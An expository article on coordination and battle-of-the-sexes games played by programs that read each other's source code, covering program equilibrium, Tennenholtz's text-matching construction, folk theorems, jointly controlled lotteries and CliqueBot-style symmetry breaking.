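# Coordination and battle-of-the-sexes games between programs that read each other's source code

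## Coordination games and programs that read each other

In a coordination game, two or more parties gain only if their choices fit together. For example, drivers must keep to the same side of the road, and when a phone call drops, one person must call back while the other waits. Usually each party must guess what the other will do. Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have also studied a variant in which each party writes a program to act in its place, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts.

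Suppose two firms' software must exchange data over one of two standards, A or B. Each firm's program picks a standard at the moment of connection, and if the picks differ, no data flows and neither firm earns anything. The firms have not talked to each other, but each program can read the other's source code before picking. Reading the code may not settle which standard they use, because each program is trying to predict a choice that may depend on its own code. The firms may also disagree about which standard is better, so that each wants a match but would like the other to give way.

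### The two games and their equilibria

If the firms do not care which standard they use, they are playing a pure coordination game. With the actions named Left and Right, and player 1's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If firm 1 prefers standard A and firm 2 prefers standard B, they are playing the battle of the sexes. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced it in 1957 with a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together, one of them at a prize fight and the other at the ballet. Some textbooks call it Bach or Stravinsky. With the payoffs that Weisstein, in *Battle of the Sexes*, uses as a typical case, the table is:

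| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. In the pure coordination game, both playing Left is one equilibrium and both playing Right is another. In a third, both players randomise. Let q be the probability that player 2 plays Left. Player 1's expected payoff is q from Left and 1 − q from Right, and player 1 will randomise only if these are equal, which requires q = 1/2. By the same reasoning, player 1 also plays Left with probability 1/2. They therefore match half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1/2. There is no fourth equilibrium, because at any other value of q player 1 has a single best reply, and player 2's best reply to that is to match it with certainty.

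The battle of the sexes also has two equilibria without randomising, both at A and both at B. For the mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability that player 2 plays A. Player 1 randomises only if A and B give the same expected payoff, so 3q = 2(1 − q) and q = 2/5. Player 2 therefore plays B, their favourite, with probability 3/5. By symmetry, player 1 plays A with probability 3/5. The players meet at A with probability 6/25, meet at B with probability 6/25, and fail to meet with probability 13/25. Each expects 1.2, which is less than the 2 a player gets from meeting at the other's favourite.

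In the mixed equilibrium, each player gets 1.2, which is no more than it could secure against an opponent trying only to minimize its payoff. This amount is called the player's minimax payoff. To calculate it for player 1, suppose player 2 tries only to hold player 1's payoff down. Player 1 will respond with whichever action gives the higher payoff, so player 2 chooses q to minimize the larger of 3q and 2(1 − q). The first expression rises with q and the second falls, so the minimum is where they are equal, which is again at q = 2/5 and gives player 1 a payoff of 1.2. By symmetry, player 2's minimax payoff is also 1.2.

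### Why the equilibria do not choose among themselves

The definition of Nash equilibrium tests a proposed pair of strategies. In a pure coordination game, it gives player 1 a reason to play A if player 2 will play A, and an equally good reason to play B if player 2 will play B. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, conclude that the best course of action in such games is in a strong sense undetermined. They also consider a broader idea of rationality, in which each player looks for the pair of strategies that is best for both and does their part in it. This is natural when interests coincide, but it guarantees a match only if there is exactly one best pair. The pure coordination game has two, so even players who both reason this way may choose different pairs and fail to match.

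The difficulty would disappear if both choosing Left gave each player 2 and both choosing Right still gave each player 1. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, would then expect the players to choose Left, because no other equilibrium is as good for them. This reasoning doesn't work in the battle of the sexes, because the players rank the two matching outcomes in opposite orders. Game theorists call the general difficulty equilibrium selection. When it fails, the result is miscoordination, in which each player plays their part in a different equilibrium. For example, if firm 1 picks A and firm 2 picks B, both get nothing.

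People coordinate better than you would expect from the payoff tables. Thomas Schelling attributed this to salience, the way one option stands out from the rest, and David Lewis to convention. Players who meet repeatedly can also rely on a past success, and *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) analyses examples in which players use precedents to match their choices. All of these depend on something outside the payoffs. Two firms that connect only once, using software they wrote beforehand, have no precedent between them, though they may have much else in common.

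Coordination can mean either of two tasks. The first is agreement, where both players must choose the same item from a list. Two copies of a deterministic program always agree, because each copy receives the same text as input and returns the same action. The second is symmetry-breaking, where players in the same position must do different things. After a dropped phone call, for example, one person must ring back while the other waits. Two copies of a deterministic program always fail at this, because both ring or both wait. They need something that differs between them, such as a random draw or a role index (a label like "player 1" or "player 2" that the environment gives to each program).

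The task that programs face in the battle of the sexes depends on how the actions are named. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a version with the same payoffs in which each player can insist or yield. If player 1 insists and player 2 yields, the payoffs are 3 and 2; if the roles are reversed, they are 2 and 3; if both insist or both yield, nobody gets anything. "Insist" means A for player 1 and B for player 2. Programs that interpret the names A and B the same way therefore have to agree on a name, whereas programs that know only "insist" and "yield" have to break a symmetry. Succeeding at one task does not ensure success at the other. Bhaskar shows this by relabelling one player's actions in a pure coordination game so that the players no longer have to act differently to match, but they still cannot tell which match to aim for. Similarly, a role index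 lets the players follow the rule "player 1 insists", but it equally lets them follow "player 2 insists", and they have to follow the same rule.

### Programs in place of players

The idea of a program game makes the firms' situation exact. It starts from a base game, the ordinary game whose actions the programs will finally choose. Let S₁ and S₂ be the two players' sets of actions in it and u₁ and u₂ their payoffs. Player 1 submits a program p₁ from a set P₁, and at the same time player 2 submits a program p₂ from a set P₂. Program p₁ takes p₂ as its input and returns an action p₁(p₂) in S₁, while p₂ takes p₁ and returns p₂(p₁) in S₂. The players then receive the base-game payoffs for that pair of actions:

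U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)) and U₂(p₁, p₂) = u₂(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)).

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) set the game up in essentially this way in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Others let a program return probabilities over actions instead of a single action. These games are also called *open-source games*, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

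A program equilibrium is a pair of programs (p₁\*, p₂\*) such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In symbols, U₁(p₁\*, p₂\*) ≥ U₁(p₁, p₂\*) for every p₁ in P₁, and U₂(p₁\*, p₂\*) ≥ U₂(p₁\*, p₂) for every p₂ in P₂. This is Nash equilibrium applied to the choice of programs, but a player who submits a different program may change the other player's action as well as their own, because the other program reads the new text.

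The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much this second effect can add. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses a version in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the base game. Now suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, because it cooperates only with its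 own clique.

Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of this program and five of a program that always defects, where each entrant plays every other once. The defectors finish with 9 points each. Each self-recognising program gets 2 points from each of the other four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Howard also saw that the scheme is fragile, because adding a few spaces to one line of the code is enough to create a second clique, whose members will defect against the first even though the two programs have no important differences.

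R. Preston McAfee had found the same construction in an unpublished 1984 article, which Howard discovered only as his own paper was going to press. In 2004 Tennenholtz named and formally defined the concept in *Program Equilibrium*, where he also gave a folk theorem, a general result on which payoffs such equilibria can reach.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reading code turns an outcome that both players want into an equilibrium, which it was not before. The two firms' situation is different, because in a coordination game every match is an equilibrium before either program reads the other and remains one afterwards. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that if a pair of definite actions is a Nash equilibrium of the base game, then the two programs that ignore their input and always play those actions are a program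 equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, "always A" against "always A" is therefore stable, and so is "always B" against "always B". The firms had no reason at the outset to expect one of these over the other, and the fact that both are stable does not give them one.

### Self-reference, halting and the author

CliqueBot has to compare another program with its own text, but it cannot contain a complete copy of itself, since that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard's solution, which he gives first in plain English and then as a working BASIC program, is to write the instructions twice, the second time inside quotation marks. The instructions are to check that the first part of the candidate text matches the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine, and Kleene's recursion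 theorem, a result in the theory of computation, provides this kind of self-reference for computable functions in general. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, instead gives every program access to its own source, and says that the results do not depend on this. Tennenholtz builds the access into his programming language, along with an expression for the index of the player whose program is running. Two identical texts can therefore act differently, which will matter for breaking symmetries.

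The other requirement is that programs halt. The obvious way to use a rival's source code is to run it. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end, so neither returns an action. Without actions there are no payoffs, and the game is not well defined. Howard imposes a time limit. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every program halts. Oesterheld allows a program that never halts to be counted as having played some default action.

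Conditional promises can fail to determine an outcome, and programs that never halt are one example. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. They solve this by letting each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment, not on the resulting action, so that every pair of texts determines a pair of actions. A program game has the same structure. A program may still try to predict its counterpart's action, provided that it eventually chooses an action of its own.

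The author chooses a program, and the program chooses an action. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe the designers as playing a higher-level game whose moves are the agents they build, while the agents play the original game after reading each other's code. Only the program reads the other side's code, because its author had to finish writing before that code was available, and in the firms' case without communicating with the other side. A program can therefore read exactly what its opponent will run and still have to follow instructions that its author based on a guess.

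There are three answers to the firms' question, which differ on where the guessing stops. On the first view, reading code solves the coordination problem, since both authors can submit the same program, which recognises its copy and specifies what each role should do. On the second, the authors still have a coordination problem because they must pick the same program out of a great many, and Kalai and colleagues grant that their own equilibria "still require a high degree of coordination". On the third, coordination comes mainly from shared salience. Authors who cannot talk may each expect the other to choose the program that stands out, and the reading of code then implements an expectation they already had.

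## The view that a shared program settles the matter

The two firms can use CliqueBot's method to settle on a standard. If both submit the same text and it specifies standard A, they connect. If one firm submits anything else, the other firm's program switches to an action that leaves the deviating firm worse off. A single text can thus serve as a contract without needing a court, since it fixes an outcome and penalises departures from it.

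The shared program can also contain a procedure instead of a fixed outcome. In a comment on his own 2009 post *Freaky Fairness*, on the forum LessWrong, cousin_it points out that programs that can read each other's code can carry out any rule for resolving a conflict, if both contain it. His example is a game of chess to decide who gets the money. Each program runs the whole game internally, using both players' chess strategies, so both arrive at the same winner. He later acknowledged a mistake in the post's main theorem, but the chess example does not depend on that theorem.

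### Tennenholtz's program

Tennenholtz wrote a general program that an author can adapt to any finite game by filling in a few constants. An action in his language is a list of probabilities. In the battle of the sexes, (1, 0) means "play A" and (3/5, 2/5) means "play A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5". For two players who are to meet at A, and with his nested conditions merged into single lines, the program is:

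```
1  X(1,2) := (2/5, 3/5)
2  X(2,1) := (3/5, 2/5)
3  X(1,1) := (1, 0)
4  X(2,2) := (1, 0)
5  IF MY_INDEX ≠ 1 AND P1 ≠ MY_PROGRAM THEN DO(X(1, MY_INDEX)); STOP
6  IF MY_INDEX ≠ 2 AND P2 ≠ MY_PROGRAM THEN DO(X(2, MY_INDEX)); STOP
7  DO(X(MY_INDEX, MY_INDEX)); STOP
```

Lines 1 and 2 store the punishments. X(1,2) is what player 2 will do if player 1 has submitted a different program, and X(2,1) is what player 1 will do if player 2 has. Both are minimax strategies, which hold the other player to their minimax payoff.

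Lines 3 and 4 store the intended outcome, with player 1's part in X(1,1) and player 2's part in X(2,2). Here both parts are "play A".

Lines 5 and 6 compare texts character by character. P1 and P2 are the complete texts that the two players submitted, and MY_PROGRAM is the text of the running program. The conditions on MY_INDEX, the role index, ensure that each copy checks only the other player's text. Tennenholtz traces the idea of treating programs as documents to John von Neumann's 1945 draft report on the EDVAC, an early computer, in which von Neumann explained that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

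A copy reaches line 7 only if the texts match. It then looks up the part for its role and plays it. The two parts are the same in this example, but they can differ. In the version of the game where each player insists or yields, the author would write "insist" in line 3 and "yield" in line 4. Both players would still submit the same text, and the role index would make the copies act differently. For the dropped phone call, the two lines would have player 1 ring back and player 2 wait.

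If firm 2 submits a different program, firm 1's copy finds the mismatch at line 6 and plays A with probability 3/5. Firm 2 then expects 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from playing A and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from playing B, so it gets 1.2 whatever its program does, compared with 2 for submitting the shared text. If firm 1 deviates instead, firm 2's copy holds it to 1.2 in the same way, compared with 3 for submitting the shared text. Tennenholtz notes that real machines store probabilities only to a limited precision. Since 2/5 and 3/5 have no finite binary expansion, a deviator might in practice get very slightly more than 1.2, which is still far below 2.

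Meeting at A was already stable without this punishment, but comparing texts changes which replies are best. Firm 2 gets 2 against "always A" with any program that ends up playing A, whereas against the text-matching program it gets 2 only by submitting an exact copy. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, observe that in the Prisoner's Dilemma a player who faces such a program can do no better than submit the same one. In the battle of the sexes, every other program does strictly worse, so an author who is confident of facing this text knows what to submit.

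### The folk theorem

Text comparison is more useful for outcomes that are not equilibria of the base game. Suppose the firms want each program to choose A or B with probability 1/2. If firm 2's program did this unconditionally, firm 1 could play A every time and expect 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is more than the 1.25 it expects from following the plan. Tennenholtz's program removes this incentive. When lines 3 and 4 contain (1/2, 1/2), a firm that submits "always A" instead triggers the punishment and expects 1.2.

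The folk theorem generalises this example. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a program equilibrium can achieve a set of payoffs if and only if the payoffs are feasible without correlation and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible without correlation if the players can produce them in expectation by each choosing a strategy, possibly a random one, and drawing their actions independently. They are individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax payoff. Tennenholtz assumes that each player picks one program with certainty, although the program may randomise.

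One half of the proof uses the program above, with any pair of strategies whose payoffs are individually rational written into lines 3 and 4. If both players submit this program, the copies match and play those strategies. If one player submits something else, the other's copy holds the deviator to at most their minimax payoff. The deviator was already getting at least that much, so they gain nothing by switching.

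The other half is that the payoffs of every program equilibrium are feasible and individually rational. They are feasible because each program outputs a strategy and the computer draws an action from each strategy separately. They are individually rational because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player in a finite two-player game has a strategy that guarantees at least their minimax payoff. Firm 1, for example, can submit a program that ignores its input and plays A with probability 2/5. It then expects 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 if firm 2 plays A and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 if firm 2 plays B, so a program equilibrium cannot leave it with less than 1.2.

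Economists had long known similar theorems for repeated games, in which players deter deviations by threatening to punish them in later rounds. A game played only once has no later rounds, but programs that compare their source code before acting can punish a deviation in the same round.

### The cost of independent draws

If the authors want a program that treats both firms equally, the words "without correlation" in the theorem become expensive.

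Let firm 1 play its favourite, A, with probability p, and let firm 2 play its favourite, B, with probability r. They meet at A with probability p(1 − r) and at B with probability (1 − p)r. Firm 1 gets 3 at A and 2 at B, and firm 2 gets the reverse, so their expected payoffs are equal only if the two meetings are equally likely. This requires p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which simplifies to p = r. Each firm then expects

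3p(1 − p) + 2p(1 − p) = 5p(1 − p).

This is largest at p = 1/2, where each firm gets 1.25. The mixed equilibrium of the base game, at p = 3/5, gives each firm 1.2, so text comparison and punishment add only 0.05 to each firm's payoff. If both firms could instead follow a single fair coin toss, they would always meet and would expect 2.5 each. Independent draws do much worse because, when the two firms' payoffs are equal, they produce a match at most half the time.

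Kalai and colleagues found a similar gap in what they call a game with fighting options. A trend setter and a copier compete for a prize, and each either fights for it in one of two styles or relinquishes it. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, both get 0. If both fight, the trend setter gets 3 and the copier gets 1 when their styles differ, and these payoffs are reversed when their styles match. If both players choose between the styles at random with equal probability, each can expect 2 from a fight.

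If each player fights with probability p, independently of the other, each expects a payoff of 2p² + 10p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 5/8, where it equals 3⅛, the figure Kalai and colleagues give for the best equal payoffs under Tennenholtz's theorem. If a shared coin flip decided who fights and who relinquishes, each player would expect 5.

Tennenholtz acknowledges the restriction in a footnote, where he says that his result involves no mixing of programs and leaves that for further study. The firms could also get round it if the environment supplied a common source of randomness. Cooper and colleagues study program games in which every program receives the same random sequence as part of its input. A shared program could then play A if the first number in the sequence was below one half and B otherwise, which would give each firm the full 2.5.

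Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, obtains correlated play without a common source of randomness. In his model, programs are deterministic, and each step a program computes slightly reduces its player's payoff. The players randomise before submitting their programs. Each writes a random string into their program, and the two programs combine the strings in a jointly controlled lottery, a draw that neither player can bias alone. Fortnow proves that if the reduction per step is small enough, equilibria of this kind come as close as desired to the payoffs of any correlated play that gives each player enough to make deviation unattractive, including a fair coin flip in the battle of the sexes. He adds that Tennenholtz's model would yield a similar result if players could choose their programs at random.

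### What the theorem leaves open

The folk theorem describes which payoffs some program equilibrium can achieve. In the battle of the sexes, these include 3 and 2 from meeting at A, 2 and 3 from meeting at B, 1.25 each from two even draws, and 1.2 each from the mixed equilibrium. There are infinitely many others. For instance, if both firms play A with probability 9/10, firm 1 expects 2.45 and firm 2 expects 1.65, and a suitable version of the program makes this an equilibrium. The theorem does not rank these outcomes or predict which one the players will reach.

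Suppose firm 1's author submits the version for A and firm 2's author submits the version for B. Each version is part of an equilibrium, but the texts differ, so each program treats the other as a deviator and plays its punishment. In this game, the two punishments together are the mixed equilibrium. Each firm has an expected payoff of 1.2, and the firms fail to connect with probability 13/25, just as they might have without reading any code.

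Tennenholtz himself later argued, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), that Nash equilibrium does not tell an agent which action to choose, because it relies on the other agents being committed to their parts. He considers that assumption unreasonably strong. He sees equilibrium as at best a partial answer to a different question, namely what behaviour a mediator with no power of enforcement could lead the agents to adopt.

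One of his mediators closely resembles a shared program. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator offers to act for both players. If both accept, it cooperates for both, and if only one accepts, it defects for that one. The players do not have to guess which protocol to use, because the mediator offers a particular one. The shared-program view is similarly persuasive when somebody has published the program. If an industry body had posted the text for A, and each firm expected the other to use it, neither would have any reason to submit something else.

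Another of Tennenholtz's mediators can settle the choice even if the agents have no expectations about each other's choice. Two agents must each pick a fast or a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6 and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4, but if they share a provider, each gets half its value, 3 or 2. Both therefore do better if they choose different providers, but each wants the fast one. The mediator promises to pay agent 1 an extra 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 an extra 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, agent 1 now does better with the fast provider and agent 2 with the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the mediator pays nothing.

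That promise gives each agent a reason to choose one action regardless of what the other does, whereas Tennenholtz's program gives an author a reason to submit a text only if the other author is likely to submit the same text. Without a mediator or a published program, each firm's author knows that the text for A is the best reply to itself, and so is the text for B.

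## Writing a fair coin flip into two programs

The two firms could use a coin to choose between the text for A and the text for B, for an expected 2.5 each. But they have no shared coin, and neither would trust one that the other had tossed in private. Tennenholtz's programs can randomise, but each draws its action after reading the other's text, so neither can read the other's draw. That is why equal treatment gave each firm at most 1.25. Fortnow's jointly controlled lottery avoids this problem because each firm draws its random numbers before submitting its program and writes them into the source code, where both programs can read them.

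An author who always writes the same number is predictable, so this kind of lottery requires authors to choose their programs at random. For programs chosen this way, Duclaux and colleagues define a mixed program equilibrium as a pair of probability distributions over programs such that neither player could raise their expected payoff by switching to a different distribution.

### The commitment folk theorem

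Kalai and colleagues use such a lottery to prove what they call a commitment folk theorem. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, they construct a single set of commitment devices. Its equilibria yield every pair of payoffs that correlated play can reach and that gives each player at least their minimax payoff. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only the payoffs that independent draws can produce. In the battle of the sexes, the larger set includes 2.5 each and every other pair of payoffs on the line between (3, 2) and (2, 3).

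A device consists of a target distribution over pairs of actions, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action. For a fair coin flip between the two standards, the target distribution puts probability 1/2 on both firms playing A and 1/2 on both playing B.

When two devices meet, they first compare target distributions. If these differ, each device plays its own fall-back action. If they are the same, the devices add their numbers r₁ and r₂ and keep only the fractional part:

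r = r₁ + r₂ − ⌊r₁ + r₂⌋,

where ⌊r₁ + r₂⌋ is the sum rounded down to a whole number. They then look up r on a line from 0 to 1, on which each outcome occupies a stretch as long as its probability. Here, both play A if r is at most 1/2, and both play B if it is greater. If firm 1 wrote 0.72 and firm 2 wrote 0.41, the sum is 1.13, r is 0.13, and they meet at A. Had firm 2 written 0.85, r would be 0.57 and they would meet at B.

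In equilibrium, both firms name the same target distribution, and each draws a number uniformly from 0 to 1. Each also draws a fall-back action from its minimax strategy, so firm 1's fall-back is A with probability 3/5 and firm 2's is B with probability 3/5.

Firm 1 cannot bias the lottery through its choice of c if firm 2 draws r₂ uniformly and independently. Adding r₂ to c and dropping the whole number is like starting at point c on a circle of circumference 1 and moving a distance r₂ around it. Since r₂ is equally likely to be any distance up to one full turn, the end point r is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. The firms meet at A when r is between 0 and 1/2, which therefore has probability 1/2 whatever c is. If c is 0.72, for instance, they meet at A exactly when r₂ is between 0.28 and 0.78, an interval of length 1/2. Choosing c at random doesn't help firm 1, because the probability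 is 1/2 for every value it might draw. By the same argument, firm 2 cannot bias the result if firm 1 draws uniformly.

Firm 1 could still depart from the plan by naming a different target distribution, such as "always A". The two distributions then differ, so firm 2's device falls back to its minimax strategy, against which firm 1 expects at most 1.2. Neither firm can gain by changing any part of its device, so the pair is an equilibrium and each firm expects 2.5.

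Kalai and colleagues trace these jointly controlled lotteries to Blum's 1983 paper on flipping a coin by telephone and to work by Aumann and Maschler on repeated games.

In the battle of the sexes, once the coin has chosen a standard, a firm that expects the other to follow it wants to follow it too, so the devices add little to the lottery. A coin alone would fail in the contest between the trend setter and the copier, who each either fight for a prize or relinquish it. A coin flip could determine who relinquishes, for an expected 5 each, but the player chosen to relinquish would ignore the result, since fighting would pay at least 2 on average and relinquishing pays nothing. The devices prevent this because the players commit to them before anybody knows the result. A player can escape the lottery only by naming a different distribution in advance, and then expects at most 2 instead of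 5.

### Matching integers and sealed numbers

Two players can produce a fair coin flip by each choosing one of two integers. Kalai and colleagues describe a contract that does this for a version of the battle of the sexes in which each player insists or yields, which they suggest thinking of as a dispute over one indivisible item, such as custody of a child. Each player signs the contract and encloses the integer 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the integers match, player 1 insists and gets 3, while player 2 yields and gets 2. If they differ, the roles and payoffs are swapped. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability has an expected payoff of 2.5, whichever integer the other encloses.

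The contract replaces the battle of the sexes with a game that is easier to solve. Player 1 now wants the integers to match, player 2 wants them to differ, and the payoffs always add up to 5. This is matching pennies with different stakes, and its only equilibrium is for both players to choose each integer with equal probability. If player 1 favoured one integer, player 2 would do better by always choosing the other. Once both players have signed, they therefore don't face a second equilibrium selection problem.

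The contract is the smallest case of a finite version of the theorem, in which every probability in the target distribution is a multiple of 1/n and the players draw their numbers from 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. With n = 2 they choose between 1/2 and 1. The fractional part of the sum is then 0 if their numbers match and 1/2 if they differ, and the two results are equally likely. Larger values of n allow finer divisions, and each number takes only about log n bits to write down.

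The envelopes matter because a player who saw the other's integer first could always win. Two authors who submit programs simultaneously don't need envelopes, since neither can read the other's text until both are final. If the players instead submit openly, one after the other, Kalai and colleagues suggest hiding the choice inside a large number. Each player publishes the product of either two or three prime numbers, and the contract compares how many primes each used. For example, 221 is 13 × 17, and 231 is 3 × 7 × 11. Anyone can factor numbers this small, but with primes of several hundred digits, only the player who multiplied them can tell whether there were two or three. Once both products are public, each player reveals the factors, and anyone can check them by multiplying.

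Such a contract has to treat any count of prime factors other than two or three as a breach. If it only checked whether the players' counts matched, player 2 could win every time by submitting a product of four primes, which would never match player 1's product of two or three. The contract also has to treat a refusal to reveal the factors as a breach, because whoever reveals last already knows who has won.

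Cryptographers define these requirements formally. According to Maji, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2011), a coin-flipping protocol should produce a fair toss when both parties are honest, and a cheat should not be able to significantly raise the probability of their preferred result. The method that uses prime numbers meets this standard only as long as factoring remains hard. If the players submit numbers simultaneously instead, a cheat has no advantage at all.

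### Two versions of CliqueBot

The matching-integers contract translates directly into source code. Each author tosses a coin and submits one of two programs, CliqueBot_0 or CliqueBot_1. These are identical except for one bit, X, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other:

```
1  IF the other text is neither CliqueBot_0 nor CliqueBot_1 THEN insist; STOP
2  Y := the bit in the other text
3  IF X xor Y xor ROLE = 1 THEN insist ELSE yield; STOP
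```

ROLE is the role index, here 0 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. The operation xor (exclusive or) gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are four cases:

| Player 1's bit | Player 2's bit | Player 1's program | Player 2's program | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 xor 0 xor 0 = 0: yields | 0 xor 0 xor 1 = 1: insists | 2, 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 xor 1 xor 0 = 1: insists | 1 xor 0 xor 1 = 0: yields | 3, 2 |
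| 1 | 0 | 1 xor 0 xor 0 = 1: insists | 0 xor 1 xor 1 = 0: yields | 3, 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 xor 1 xor 0 = 0: yields | 1 xor 1 xor 1 = 1: insists | 2, 3 |

Exactly one program insists in every row, so the programs never miscoordinate. Player 1 gets their favourite outcome when the bits differ. If player 1 writes 1 with probability p and player 2 writes 1 with probability q, the bits differ with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is 1/2 for any p when q = 1/2. If both authors toss fair coins, each has an expected payoff of 2.5.

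The lottery works even though the programs can read each other's bits before acting, because line 1 forces each author to fix a bit before seeing the other's, just as the envelope does. Suppose a cheating author replaces the bit with an instruction that computes whichever value wins against Y. The resulting program is neither CliqueBot_0 nor CliqueBot_1, so the other program stops at line 1 and insists, and the cheat gets 2 by yielding or 0 by insisting. Any other departure has the same result, so no deviation gives more than 2, which is less than the 2.5 from taking part.

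The fall-back action in line 1 is harsher than it looks. A minimax strategy would hold a deviator to 1.2, but only if the deviating program cannot see which action the strategy has selected. Kalai and colleagues draw the fall-back in advance and rule out devices that could react to it, but a program that reads source code could react. If firm 1's author drew the fall-back at random beforehand and wrote the result into the source code, a deviating program could read it and match it, getting 2 with probability 3/5 and 3 with probability 2/5. Its expected payoff would be 2.4, just below the 2.5 from the lottery. A program that always insists holds the deviator to 2, and one that draws its fall-back at run time, as Tennenholtz's does, holds it to 1.2.

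Insisting also does well against some simpler opponents. CliqueBot gets 3 against a program that always yields and against one that predicts its opponent's action and plays the best reply. It gets nothing against a program that always insists or against a member of a rival clique that also falls back on insisting.

### Identical programs and the role index

The role index in line 3 is essential when the programs' actions are labelled only "insist" and "yield". Suppose the environment does not supply one, and line 3 tests only whether X xor Y is 1. If both authors wrote the same bit, both programs compute 0 and yield. If they wrote different bits, both programs compute 1 and insist. Each program gets a payoff of zero in either case.

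A better formula can make the programs coordinate when their bits differ. For instance, the program with the 1 could insist and the program with the 0 could yield. But no formula works when the bits are equal, because the two texts are then identical, and identical deterministic programs with no role index always act alike.

If the firms' programs share the names A and B, they only have to agree, and the table's four rows reduce to a rule without a role index. Each program plays A if the bits differ and B if they are equal. The random bits then serve only to make the choice fair.

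In repeated games too, deterministic programs can fail to act differently when they need to. *The Darwin Game* is a programming tournament in which two programs each name a number from 0 to 5 every round and score what they named if the total is at most 5. Two programs share the points equally if they take turns naming 3 while the other names 2. A contestant warned in a comment that two deterministic programs can get stuck alternating on the same schedule, both naming 2 in one round, which wastes a point, and both naming 3 in the next, which scores nothing. The contestant therefore thought it a mistake not to randomise.

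Longer random numbers make identical texts rare. In distributed computing, the general task of singling out one of several identical machines is called leader election. In a simple scheme, each side tosses a coin n times, the two exchange the resulting n-bit numbers, and the side with the larger number becomes the leader. The scheme fails only if the numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Two programs exchange their numbers by reading each other's source. If the leader insists on its preferred outcome and both players get zero in a tie, each player's expected payoff is 2.5 × (1 − 2⁻ⁿ). This is 1.25 with one bit and about 2.498 with ten. With twenty bits, a tie occurs less than once in a million games.

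Leader election assumes, however, that each side actually tosses its coins. An author who wants to insist can write the largest possible number instead. If both authors do this, the texts are identical and neither gets anything. The rule that picks the leader must therefore be one that neither author can exploit, and adding on a circle suggests such a rule. Let the authors choose from the numbers 0 to N − 1, where N is odd. Each program subtracts the other's number from its own and adds N if the result is negative. It insists if the answer is between 1 and (N − 1)/2, and yields if the answer is larger. When one program's answer is d, the other's is N − d, so exactly one of them insists unless the numbers are equal. Each number beats half of the other numbers and loses to the rest, so no choice is better than any other against an author who draws uniformly at random. With N = 3, this is rock,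 paper, scissors. The lottery is fair and the two programs need no role index. When N is large, the chance of a tie is negligible.

### Coins made from the source texts

Two programs that differ anywhere, even in a comment, can use the difference to break the symmetry between them. They could compare their texts alphabetically and play the outcome that the earlier one prefers. In a repeated game, they could favour the earlier text in even rounds and the later one in odd rounds, which treats both equally over time. The battle of the sexes has only one round, so they can't alternate, and an author who knew the rule would start the program with whatever character comes first in the alphabet to get the preferred outcome.

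A hash function appears to solve this. It turns a text of any length into a short string of bits, and changing a single character changes the string unpredictably. Suppose both programs join player 1's text to player 2's, hash the result, and play A if the last bit is 1 and B if it is 0. Both programs hash the same two texts in the same order, so they always agree. Neither author has to toss a coin, and the result looks random.

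This rule makes sense only if the programs' recognition test ignores part of the text, such as the comments, so that authors can submit different texts and still belong to the same clique. That freedom also allows cheating. If firm 1's author can predict firm 2's text exactly, the author can compute the hash before submitting. If the last bit is 0, the author adds a comment and computes the hash again. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so it takes two attempts on average, and the chance that ten in a row fail is 1 in 1,024. Firm 1 then gets 3 almost every time and firm 2 gets 2.

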